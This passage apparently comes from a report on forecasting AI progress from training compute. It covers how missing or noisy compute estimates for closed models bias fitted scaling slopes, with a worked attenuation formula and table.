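Forecasting from compute requires knowing how much the latest models used. *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem* (Costa, 2026) covers 62 selected systems released up to August 2026. All 35 with open weights had a training compute estimate, but 19 of the 27 closed ones had none, including every closed 2026 system in the sample. The sample includes many of the most important models, but it isn't complete.

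Costa also looked for systems with both a compute estimate and a METR time horizon, and found seven. All 26 systems with a time horizon were closed, so no open model had both numbers. The gaps aren't random, because developers decide what to disclose. A compute curve for recent models is therefore mostly a curve for open models, and applying it to closed ones assumes that both kinds get the same return on compute.

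Company spending is better documented. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* puts Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. But these totals don't show how much Anthropic spent on training any one model.

Outsiders' estimates of a closed model's compute can vary widely. The two figures for GPT-4.5 used above, 10 and 190 times GPT-4's compute, differ by a factor of 19.

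As the second section noted, random errors in compute estimates flatten a fitted slope. The size of the effect depends on how widely the models differ in compute. The fitted slope is on average

true slope × V / (V + W)

where V is the variance of the models' true log compute and W is the variance of the errors. Suppose the true slope is 12 points per tenfold increase in compute and the models are evenly spread over a range of log compute. The fitted slopes would be:

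| Largest compute divided by smallest | Estimates typically off by a factor of 2 | Estimates typically off by a factor of 3 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 6 points | 3 points |
| 100 | 9 points | 7 points |
| 10,000 | 11 points | 10 points |

Poor compute estimates distort the fitted slope most when the models used similar amounts of compute, as most leading ones did in the years after GPT-4. Adding models with equally poor estimates wouldn't help, because it would only make the wrong slope more precise.

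A slope that is too flat also makes better methods look more important, because whatever compute doesn't explain goes into b. If errors had lowered Ho and colleagues' k by a fifth and the total rate of improvement stayed the same, their estimate would rise from 6× to about 14× a year. They avoided most of this problem by taking k from Llama models, whose sizes and token counts Meta publishes.

Some errors make the slope too steep instead of too flat. This can happen when an outsider guesses that a model must be large because it performs well, which builds the expected relationship into the data. Better methods also steepen the slope in a sample where newer models have more compute. When Ho and colleagues fitted all models together, k rose from 0.168 to 0.22, so the upward bias in their data was probably stronger than the downward bias.
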